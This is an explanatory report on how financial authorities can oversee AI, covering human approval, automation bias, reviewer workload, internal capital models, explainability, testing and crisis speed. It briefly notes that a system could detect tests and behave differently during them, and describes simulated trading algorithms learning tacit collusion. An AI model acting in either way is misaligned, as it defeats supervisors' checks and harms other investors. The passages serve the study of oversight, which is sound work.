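A supervisor could apply a similar test to a bank by asking the treasurer's department to manage the bank's cash for a day without the AI, and seeing whether it copes. This would be harder to fake than a signature, which doesn't easily show whether the treasurer thought for herself.

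Shared models need a different limit, such as a cap on the share of a market that relies on one model, much as existing rules cap how much a bank may lend to one borrower. To enforce a cap, authorities would have to know which base model each product uses, since two funds with different suppliers may be using the same one. They would also have to tell some firms to use a model that those firms consider worse. It would probably be sensible to collect the information first and set a cap only if it showed that a large part of an important market depended on one model.

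Limiting the use of AI in an authority's own decisions is simpler, but it costs more money. The authority has to employ analysts even though AI does their work better on most days, and in a typical OECD country it could have to pay them through 42 quiet years for each year of crisis. A finance ministry looking for savings would see their jobs as an early target. An authority that wanted to keep the analysts would be wise to put the requirement in law, or at least in a published policy, before AI made them look unnecessary.

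## Whether human approval is a real check

Almost everyone in this debate wants a person to approve AI's most important proposals. The FSB asks firms to set triggers for human approval, the ECB leaves decisions to its supervisors, and Kulveit and colleagues favour compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. Danielsson expects banks to remove the person once AI saves them enough money. Even if banks keep a person in that role, that person may not achieve much.

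Human approval means that a person must accept an AI system's proposal before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this having a human "in the loop" and distinguishes it from two looser arrangements. A human "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, while a human "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall results.

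Suppose a bank's AI proposes to release a £400,000 payment, and a clerk has to approve it. She needs time to look at the payment. She also needs information that doesn't come from the AI, such as the original invoice, because otherwise she can only check whether the AI's account is internally consistent. She needs enough skill to recognise a forged invoice. And she has to be free to refuse, which she isn't if refusing takes a two-page form and approving takes one click. If she lacks any of these, she will probably approve nearly everything, and the bank's records will look much the same as if she had checked.

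### What Green found in 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

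An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks "approve". Requiring officials to use discretion demands more of them, but Green found they often use it badly. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently made the opposite mistake and detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. None of the seven documents that required meaningful input defined it precisely, although they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and consider other information.

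Green also objects that human approval makes a faulty system look safe and moves the blame to a junior employee. *Crediting Humans* (2025) makes a similar point about consumer lending, where a human in the loop can serve to assign liability as well as to correct mistakes. The clerk with the £400,000 payment may therefore be there mainly so that the bank has someone to blame.

He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works, and then to get public approval, before they adopt it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. Most of his evidence comes from courts, police and welfare offices, where the algorithm usually produces a simple score. Newer experiments cover language models and lending.

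### Experiments with bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Human approval can prevent only errors of commission, because a clerk who reviews the payments an AI flags doesn't see the ones it misses.

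The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that compared doctors who got sound AI advice with doctors who got flawed advice. All of them had trained in using ChatGPT or a similar model. The trial's registry entry on Veeva gives an enrolment of 44. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, each doctor diagnosed six cases and could ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions that half the doctors saw for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others.

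If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the bad advice lowered accuracy on those cases by about 23 percentage points. But both groups had AI advice, so the comparison can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. ChatGPT also gave bad advice far more often than a bank would tolerate from a product. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, though reviewers might be even less likely to notice them.

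The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. A bank could cheaply reduce the effect of extra work by making refusal as easy as approval.

Some of this research probably exaggerates the danger for finance. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who knew little about the tasks and had no stake in them. A bank's reviewers know their work and could lose their jobs over a bad mistake. The Pakistani doctors were also professionals, but they were working on written cases, so no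 patient would suffer from their mistakes.

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the whole job herself, so the bank loses most of the time that AI was supposed to save.

### Experiments with loan officers

Lending experiments show that people can also trust AI too little. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's risk score as a percentage, and others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off.

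Specialists who saw the simpler signal, with its cut-off at 50%, were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score, so the full score improved accuracy by only about 2 points. The economists estimate that the simpler signal closed 40% of the gap between decisions made with the full score and the best possible ones, leaving about 6 points. The specialists in this experiment knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, and in such cases a reviewer's freedom to reject the AI's advice makes decisions worse than following it every time.

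*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans that went through the human process. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones. This counts against the usual policy of sending the hard cases to a person.

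Tian Lu of Arizona State University got a more encouraging result in a field experiment. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), he says that loan evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The gains came from a few cases where evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Evaluators who could see the factors behind a recommendation didn't overrule the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so, because they could spot factors that contradicted each other. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the gain is unclear.

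Human reviewers don't always make AI advice worse, even when they have little to correct. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank, in which giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice didn't lower its quality.

These results are easier to reconcile if approval helps mainly when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, or can see a fault in its reasoning. A loan officer who has visited a shop and found the shelves empty can improve on the AI's decision, but a colleague who has only read the same file as the AI probably can't.

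None of these experiments tested bank supervisors, who may find it harder to learn when to refuse. A loan officer usually finds out within a few years whether a borrower repaid. A supervisor who accepts a bad recovery plan may not find out until the bank gets into trouble, and by then she may have changed jobs.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the work once AI does most of it. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes its design. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted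 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or large. The patients also differed between the two periods. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. But the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect how many adenomas they found.

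A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

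Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have become temporarily less attentive without losing any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

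The medical results apply only partly to finance. Endoscopists practise one visual skill many times a week, whereas a supervisor may judge a failing bank only a few times in her career, so she has less skill to lose and less chance to recover it. The Polish doctors also had an average of 28 years' experience before they started using AI. For an authority, the larger risk may be recruits who have only ever checked an AI's work, and neither study followed such people. The Polish study is a good reason for an authority to test its staff without AI occasionally, but it can't be used to estimate how much skill they will lose.

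### Twelve reviewers and 10,000 alerts

Even skilled and attentive reviewers have limited time. Suppose an authority uses AI to search trading records for market abuse, and twelve staff each spend 120 hours a month reviewing its alerts. If the AI raises 10,000 alerts a month, the staff have an average of 8.6 minutes for each.

Suppose that 1% of all cases are true breaches. The AI flags 90% of the breaches (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the innocent cases (its specificity). It must check about 171,000 cases to raise 10,000 alerts, and roughly 1,710 of those cases are breaches. It flags 1,540 of the breaches and 8,460 innocent cases, so only about 15% of the alerts are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 85% of the time. Reviewers never see the other 170 breaches because the AI doesn't flag them.

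The table shows what happens if the number of cases grows tenfold and the authority hires nobody. The last column also assumes that the AI improves enough to ignore 99% of innocent cases.

| | Now | Ten times the cases | Ten times the cases, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 10,000 | 100,000 | 32,300 |
| Real breaches among them | 1,540 | 15,400 | 15,400 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 15% | 48% |
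| Minutes for each alert | 8.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Staff needed to keep 8.6 minutes | 12 | 120 | 39 |

In 0.9 minutes a reviewer can read the AI's summary of a case but not the trading records behind it, so as volume grows she loses independent information as well as time. Better AI helps a great deal, but even a system that never raised a false alarm would send the twelve reviewers 15,400 real breaches a month, leaving less than six minutes for each.

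### Approving what agents do

Banks and insurers described similar limits at three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025 on what was slowing their use of AI. According to its summary (Bank of England, 2026), several participants said their usual way of validating models wouldn't be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, and agents also called into question the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and on limiting what those systems can do.

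The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from financial firms, technology companies and universities. On 9 February 2026, members noted that keeping a human in the loop "may become increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets as well as the back office (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor the separate parts of a system in real time. In June, members observed that firms rely widely on human approval but that it "may not be practical in all contexts" (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They suggested more wargaming, in which people simulate what could go wrong.

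These are opinions, and nobody at the meetings seems to have offered figures. Firms that want to use agents also stand to save money if regulators accept fewer human checks. But the difficulty they describe is plausible. If an agent takes 40 steps to settle an insurance claim, a person who approves every step saves little time, while one who approves only the final payment may never learn that the agent misread the policy at step six.

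### Sampling, tiers and AI that checks AI

Reviewers could check a random sample instead of every decision. If they examine 300 decisions carefully and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 8.6 minutes per decision, this takes 43 hours, whether the AI made 10,000 decisions that month or 100,000. But a 1% error rate would still mean 1,000 bad decisions out of 100,000, and checking a sample afterwards wouldn't prevent them.

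Sampling is also a slow way to find what an AI missed. In the market abuse example, only about one in 940 of the unflagged cases is a breach, so reviewers would need about 135 hours to find each one. A quicker test is to slip 50 deliberately bad proposals into the reviewers' queue and count how many they refuse. This would give a bank the kind of evidence Green asks for, and a supervisor could ask to see the results.

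Another reply is tiered approval, in which people spend more time on riskier cases. The twelve reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the 2,000 riskiest alerts and still have 3.3 minutes for each of the rest. This works only if the ranking is good, and the AI often supplies the ranking, as it does in the bond-screening tool that Perez-Cruz and colleagues built. The car loan experiment also suggests that extra time isn't enough for difficult cases. Reviewers should also have information about those cases that the AI lacks.

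A firm could also have one AI check another, which needs no extra human reviewers. Suppose a system makes a million decisions with 10,000 errors, and a second system catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 1,000 get through. If half of the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, 5,500 get through. A checker can also rely too much on another program's assurances, and *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models do this when they look for security flaws in software.

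Having a person oversee the two systems doesn't fully restore an independent check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of how people judge AI output, and stresses how hard it is to help people judge well after they have seen the answer of an AI they know is usually right.

It would probably be best to keep advance approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and to give the approver her own source of information. Firms could review a sample of most other decisions, using AI checkers to direct reviewers to likely mistakes. There would be fewer approvals, but a supervisor would have more reason to believe that each one was a real check.

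### Reasons that a firm can challenge

An authority that uses AI to act against a firm must follow a fair process as well as reach an accurate decision. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator that wants to fine a firm must give written reasons and consider the firm's response. It must usually also show the firm the material it relied on and any material that might undermine its case. The firm can then take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. Similarly, under the 2013 EU regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, the ECB must normally hear the bank first, state its reasons, and base its decision only on objections the bank could comment on. In an emergency, it can act first and hear the bank afterwards.

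These laws contain no exception for AI, so the authority must give the firm the same reasons whatever software it used. Suppose a supervisor tells a bank to hold another £200 million of capital because an AI system rated its property loans 7.8 out of 10 for risk. The bank can't respond to the rating alone, but if the supervisor writes that 40 of the 60 loans she examined had valuations more than three years old, it can produce newer valuations or admit that it has none. Someone at the authority has to go back to the loans to give that kind of reason.

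Such reasons are harder to give when the AI compared the bank with its rivals. The bank has no right to see the rivals' confidential files, so it may learn that it is unusual but be unable to check the comparison. Supervisors compared banks with each other long before they had AI, and they can disclose averages or ranges without naming banks. But the more the case depends on patterns across many banks' files, the less of it the bank can test.

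Data protection law gives individuals, such as rejected borrowers, some further rights that banks don't have. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Green reports that Britain's data protection regulator has said a decision doesn't escape this limit just because a human rubber-stamped it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender formally decides. Britain has since allowed more automated decisions under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people keep the right to contest them and to ask for human intervention.

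American courts have sometimes accepted much less. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court let judges consider an algorithm's risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept discretion over how to use it. If courts applied this reasoning to bank supervision, a supervisor's formal power to disagree with the AI could be enough, even if she never used it.

The duty to give reasons has a similar weakness. A court can check whether the facts in a letter are true and whether they justify the decision, but it can't easily tell whether the supervisor reached the decision herself or asked a language model to write a convincing defence of what the AI had proposed. An authority could make this easier to tell by recording what the AI recommended, which documents the supervisor opened and what she changed. She would also have a good reason to check the decision if she knew she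 might have to defend it at a hearing without the software.

But firms challenge only decisions that hurt them. If an AI summary leaves out a serious problem and the supervisor closes the file, the bank has no reason to complain, and depositors don't know there was anything to challenge.

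## Whether supervisors can understand the models they oversee

A bank also has little reason to complain about a model that makes its loans look safe. Supervisors have faced this problem with the internal models banks use to calculate their minimum capital, the closest precedent for supervising AI. Economists have measured how well supervisors kept those models in check.

### How an estimate of default sets a bank's capital

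Under Basel II, a set of international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. It must hold capital of at least 8% of that total. In the standard approach, a loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a £100 million loan requires £8 million of capital. A bank with an approved internal model instead estimates the probability that the company will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight.

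With the formula's usual assumptions, an estimate of 1% gives a risk weight of about 92%, so the loan needs £7.4 million of capital. An estimate of 0.5% gives a risk weight of about 70% and a requirement of £5.6 million, which saves the bank £1.8 million of capital on a loan that is just as risky. The saving is smaller for borrowers that already look risky. Cutting an estimate from 2.5% to 2% saves only about £0.6 million.

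A bank that needs less capital can lend more with the same money, so it gains from low estimates of its risk. It can get them without lying, for example by building five reasonable versions of a model and submitting the one with the lowest estimate.

An error in a bank's estimated default rate may take years to show up in its actual defaults. Suppose a bank has 200 loans and estimates that 0.5% will default each year, which is one loan. If the true rate is 1%, the bank will still see one default or none in about 40% of years.

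### Different estimates for the same borrower

German banks moved to internal models one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. For several years, a company could have loans from two banks that both estimated its probability of default, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the two estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower, enough to cut the requirement on a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

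The data covered loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks used internal models, but they accounted for about half of the loans. Every year, more of the borrowers covered by the new approach defaulted than the banks had predicted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had.

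Part of the period was a recession, when most models that learn from the past will be too optimistic. But the same banks' estimates weren't too low for loans still on the standard approach. The banks also charged more interest on the loans under internal models, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. (The economists had to work out the interest rates indirectly, for a smaller sample.)

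Supervisors had examined these models before approving them. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but their estimates of default risk were too low overall. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have been reassured.

Behn and colleagues found that banks didn't noticeably lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and that the errors were larger for loans made after the reform. They don't accuse the banks of fraud. They compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result.

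In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for the same large, shared loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. The gap between banks with little capital and those with plenty was as large as one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%.

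The pattern remained when the economists allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Both findings suggest that the pattern does not arise simply because banks with little capital are more optimistic. The figures are from a preliminary version, but Plosser and Santos (2018) reported the same pattern in a journal article, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*.

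Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to compare the answers of different banks' AI systems. But Plosser and Santos point out that a bank that expects to be compared with others may report whatever it thinks they will report.

### The European Central Bank's review

The ECB began reviewing banks' internal models at the start of 2016 and published the results in April 2021 in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models*. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as highly severe, though some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently.

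The corrections added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets that the models covered. At the 8% minimum, that means another €22 billion of capital. The ECB (2021) said that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

Serious problems were especially common where defaults are rare, such as in lending to large companies and other banks, partly because the banks had few defaults of their own to learn from. Inspectors made at least one severe finding in 96% of investigations in these areas.

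The review is good evidence that a determined authority can find faults in complicated models and make banks correct them. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models, with restrictions on some. But the review was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had ever run, and it took about five years. An AI supplier might update its product many times in that period.

### A limit that doesn't require understanding

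Regulators have also limited how far a bank can lower its capital requirements by using its own models. Basel III, the successor to Basel II, includes an output floor. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The EU started to phase in the floor in 2025 and is due to reach the full level in 2030.

Suppose the standard approach gives a bank £80 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give £50 billion. The floor is £58 billion, so the bank needs at least £4.64 billion of capital instead of £4 billion. If its staff then find a way to lower the models' figure to £45 billion, the minimum stays at £4.64 billion.

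A supervisor can enforce the capital floor without knowing how the bank's models work. But a bank with unusually safe loans has to hold more capital than those loans require. It also has less reason to prefer a safe borrower to a risky one with the same standard risk weight, which is the problem internal models were meant to solve.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, suggests output floors for complex AI models that calculate capital, or allowing such models only for certain kinds of risk. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

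The same idea could work for other tasks. A bank could let an AI system manage its cash but never let the total fall below £2 billion, whatever the system recommends. The supervisor would have to judge whether £2 billion is enough, which is difficult, but she wouldn't have to understand the system.

### How far AI resembles an internal model

AI creates some of the same problems for supervisors as banks' internal models do. The bank knows more about the system than the supervisor does, and it benefits when the results look safe. The supervisor approves the system as it is on one date, but the bank's incentives continue to influence the system afterwards.

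A bank's internal credit model makes one kind of prediction, and defaults eventually show whether it was right. An AI agent might answer customers, move cash and write code, and for much of this work there is no record of right answers. A typical model for company loans relies mainly on accounting figures such as debt and profit, while a large language model has billions of parameters and can give two different answers to the same question.

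AI is easier to supervise in some ways. OpenAI gains nothing from lowering a German bank's capital requirement, so a model it sells is less likely to be biased towards a lower one. The bank could still introduce that bias itself, because it chooses the supplier, writes the instructions and decides which version to keep. A supervisor can also run an AI system thousands of times in an afternoon, without waiting for loans to go bad.

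### Explaining one decision

How well a supervisor needs to understand an AI system depends on what she wants to find out. Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans and manage its cash. A rejected customer wants to know why the bank turned him down. The central bank wants to know what the cash system would do if depositors started withdrawing their money. A conduct supervisor wants to know whether the lending system treats similar customers alike, which she can test without seeing inside it.

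Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can follow how it works, and explainable if someone can say why it produced a particular result. A short decision tree is both. A large neural network isn't interpretable, but several methods can explain its results afterwards. SHAP, one of the most common methods among British financial firms, assigns each input a share of the prediction.

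For example, suppose a model predicts a 4% chance of default for the average applicant and 12% for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment. It would predict 6% if it had only the applicant's income, and 8% if it had only the missed payment. The low income therefore adds 2 percentage points if SHAP counts it first (from 4% to 6%) and 4 points if it counts it second (from 8% to 12%), an average of 3. The missed payment adds 4 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 5. The two averages add up to the full 8-point difference.

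Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the averages. The result shows that the missed payment raised the prediction by 5 points, but not whether that increase is reasonable.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several further weaknesses of these explanation methods. An explanation may not match what the model actually did, and a small change to the application can produce a very different explanation. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct, and a firm could design a model so that its explanations mislead.

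A customer who was refused a loan may get more from a counterfactual, which identifies the smallest change that would have altered the decision, such as earning £5,000 more. This helps the customer decide whether to apply again, but it doesn't tell a supervisor whether the bank's threshold makes sense.

Language models add another difficulty because their explanations of their own recommendations may not describe the calculations that led to them. If a supervisor asks a model why it recommended refusing a loan, it will produce a fluent answer, but it generates that answer as new text after making the recommendation.

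Authorities disagree about how well firms must understand the models they buy. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a model that a firm doesn't fully understand isn't fit for purpose. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every large language model, since even the developers can't fully explain how one works. Japan's Financial Services Agency takes a more practical position, accepting that a firm may have to check a supplier's model with the best information it can get, though that may be very little.

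Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use some hard-to-explain models if those models perform better and the firms have adequate safeguards. This policy makes more sense for a fraud filter than for a system whose worst mistakes would appear only in a crisis.

### Testing a system from outside

A supervisor can learn a lot about a system by giving it test cases and recording the results. To check a lending system for discrimination, she could submit 10,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the system refuses noticeably more of the women, she has evidence of discrimination, whatever explanation the software produces.

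Reviewers can estimate how often a system fails from a sample of its past decisions, and the same arithmetic works on tests run before launch, where it can cover much rarer failures. Software can complete 30,000 varied tests overnight. If a payments agent makes no forbidden payments in those tests, it would probably make one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar cases. This result holds only for cases like those tested, and only until someone updates the system. A system could also pass by detecting the tests and behaving differently during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

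Researchers have started to test language models on financial work. GFMA's *AI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) lists a BIS working paper on AI agents that manage cash in payment systems. In the paper's experiments, researchers gave ChatGPT invented situations in which a bank was short of cash and had to choose which payments to make first. Without special training, ChatGPT held some cash back and gave priority to urgent payments, much as a careful cash manager would.

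This is encouraging for routine work, but the test involved only one agent in situations that people wrote for it. In a real payment system, each bank prefers to wait for incoming money before it pays out its own. If every bank's agent waits for the others, payments can stop even though each agent is acting prudently. In the market experiments, language-model agents did at least trade with each other, but those experiments are weak evidence about a market under stress.

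### Algorithms that collude without communicating

Systems that look harmless in separate tests can cause harm together. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several trading algorithms received the true value of an asset before trading it. The algorithms couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate, but they learned to trade cautiously, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

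Cautious trading can be profitable because a large order moves the price. Suppose two funds know that an asset priced at £100 is worth £105, and each unit either fund buys raises the price by 2p. Both funds pay the final price for all their units.

| What the funds buy | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units each | £103.60 | £126 each |
| 60 units each | £102.40 | £156 each |
| 90 units and 60 units | £103.00 | £180 for the larger buyer, £120 for the smaller |

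Both funds do better if each buys 60 units, but either could earn more that day by buying 90, so in a competitive market both buy 90. The price then ends up closer to the true value, which is better for everyone else who trades on it.

The simulated algorithms used a simple method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table that estimates how much every possible trade is worth in each situation. It usually makes the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as it learns.

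One of the two ways the algorithms reached the cautious outcome relied on the last price, which was a good guide to what rivals had done when there was little random trading by others. The algorithms traded cautiously if the price had moved only moderately and aggressively if it had moved a lot. In the example, a fund that switched to 90 units would gain £24 on the first day, but then lose £30 on each day that both funds bought 90. The algorithms learned to respond to prices this way from their own profits, without any information about who else was trading.

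When random trading was heavy, the price no longer showed what rivals had done, but the algorithms often became cautious because of a flaw in how they learn. After each trade, the algorithm replaces its old estimate of that trade's value with a weighted average of the old estimate and the new result. Suppose the new result counts for 10%, and the estimates are £126 for a trade of 90 units and £120 for a trade of 60 units. Random buyers then push the price above £105, and the larger trade loses £300. Leaving aside the value of future trades, its new estimate is (0.9 × £126) + (0.1 × −£300) = £83.40, which is below the £120 estimate for the smaller trade.

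After an unlucky loss on the larger trade, the algorithm rates the smaller one higher, so it rarely tries the larger one again and may never correct its estimate. After a lucky profit, it repeats the larger trade, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down. Over time, all the algorithms tend to abandon large trades, and they all profit as a result.

It is hard to predict how trading algorithms will behave under stress because the reasons for their behavior can change with market conditions. A supervisor who tested them in a calm market would find them responding to each other's trades. In a turbulent market, the same algorithms could reach a similar result for a different reason, so a remedy that worked in the calm market might fail.

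Explaining single trades wouldn't help much either, because an explanation might show only that an algorithm bought 60 units after a small price move, which looks like ordinary caution. In competition cases, authorities usually look for communication or other evidence of a shared plan, and here there are no messages to find. Dou and colleagues conclude that current law leaves this behaviour largely unaddressed.

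Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't exist without an agreement or intent. He has a point about the definition, and it would be unfair to fine a fund for trading cautiously when nobody had planned anything. But other investors face worse prices even without an agreement. In the simulations, when the algorithms made higher profits, prices were less accurate and trading was harder.

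The simulations don't show that this is happening in real markets. Real trading firms may use more sophisticated algorithms, and new competitors can enter a profitable market. The effect was also weaker when more algorithms took part. The paper hadn't been peer-reviewed when the economists released it in July 2025.

An authority could test for collusion by running several firms' algorithms together in a simulated market and comparing their profits with the competitive level. It can calculate that level in a simulation because it knows the asset's true value, which nobody knows in a real market. Firms would probably resist handing over their trading software, so the authority might have to run the test on the firms' own computers. If the algorithms did collude, it could require changes without proving that anyone intended them to.

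### Who can test the most advanced models

Financial authorities can usually buy access to a commercial AI model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's consent to test it before release. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments and AI companies agreed on a plan to test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

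The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that isn't a financial regulator, runs Britain's tests. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year.

The agreements didn't guarantee access in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

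In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in the Indian Express.

No financial supervisor seems to have announced a similar agreement. The Bank of England could ask AISI to test, for example, how a model manages a bank's cash while depositors are leaving, or whether many copies of it sell assets at the same time. But a test of the underlying model wouldn't cover the instructions, data and tools that each bank adds.

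Supervisors have to get that information from the banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about advanced AI. The regulators want to know whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they use Chinese technology. A bank that says it can control these systems should be able to support that claim with test results.

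On 26 November 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation, particularly with China, to test new models before and after release (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). China isn't among the ten members of the existing international network for AI evaluation, which include the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

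Authorities can already test many Chinese models after release without permission, because several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. Testing before release would be much harder to arrange, because American and Chinese companies would have to show unreleased products to foreign officials. If Politico's report is right, the White House was reluctant to allow that even for Britain.

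## Whether authorities can act fast enough in a crisis

No test before release covers every situation, so authorities may learn how AI systems behave together only once a crisis has begun. Two earlier episodes, neither caused by modern AI, give an idea of how much time they would have. Fairly simple trading algorithms drove much of the American stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, and people moving their money online drove the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

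### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 600 points between 2:42 and 2:47. It was already down that day, and the fall left it almost 1,000 points, or 9%, below the previous close. Twenty minutes later it had regained most of the 600 points. In the meantime, some people sold shares in Accenture, a consulting company, for one cent each, down from about $40 earlier that afternoon.

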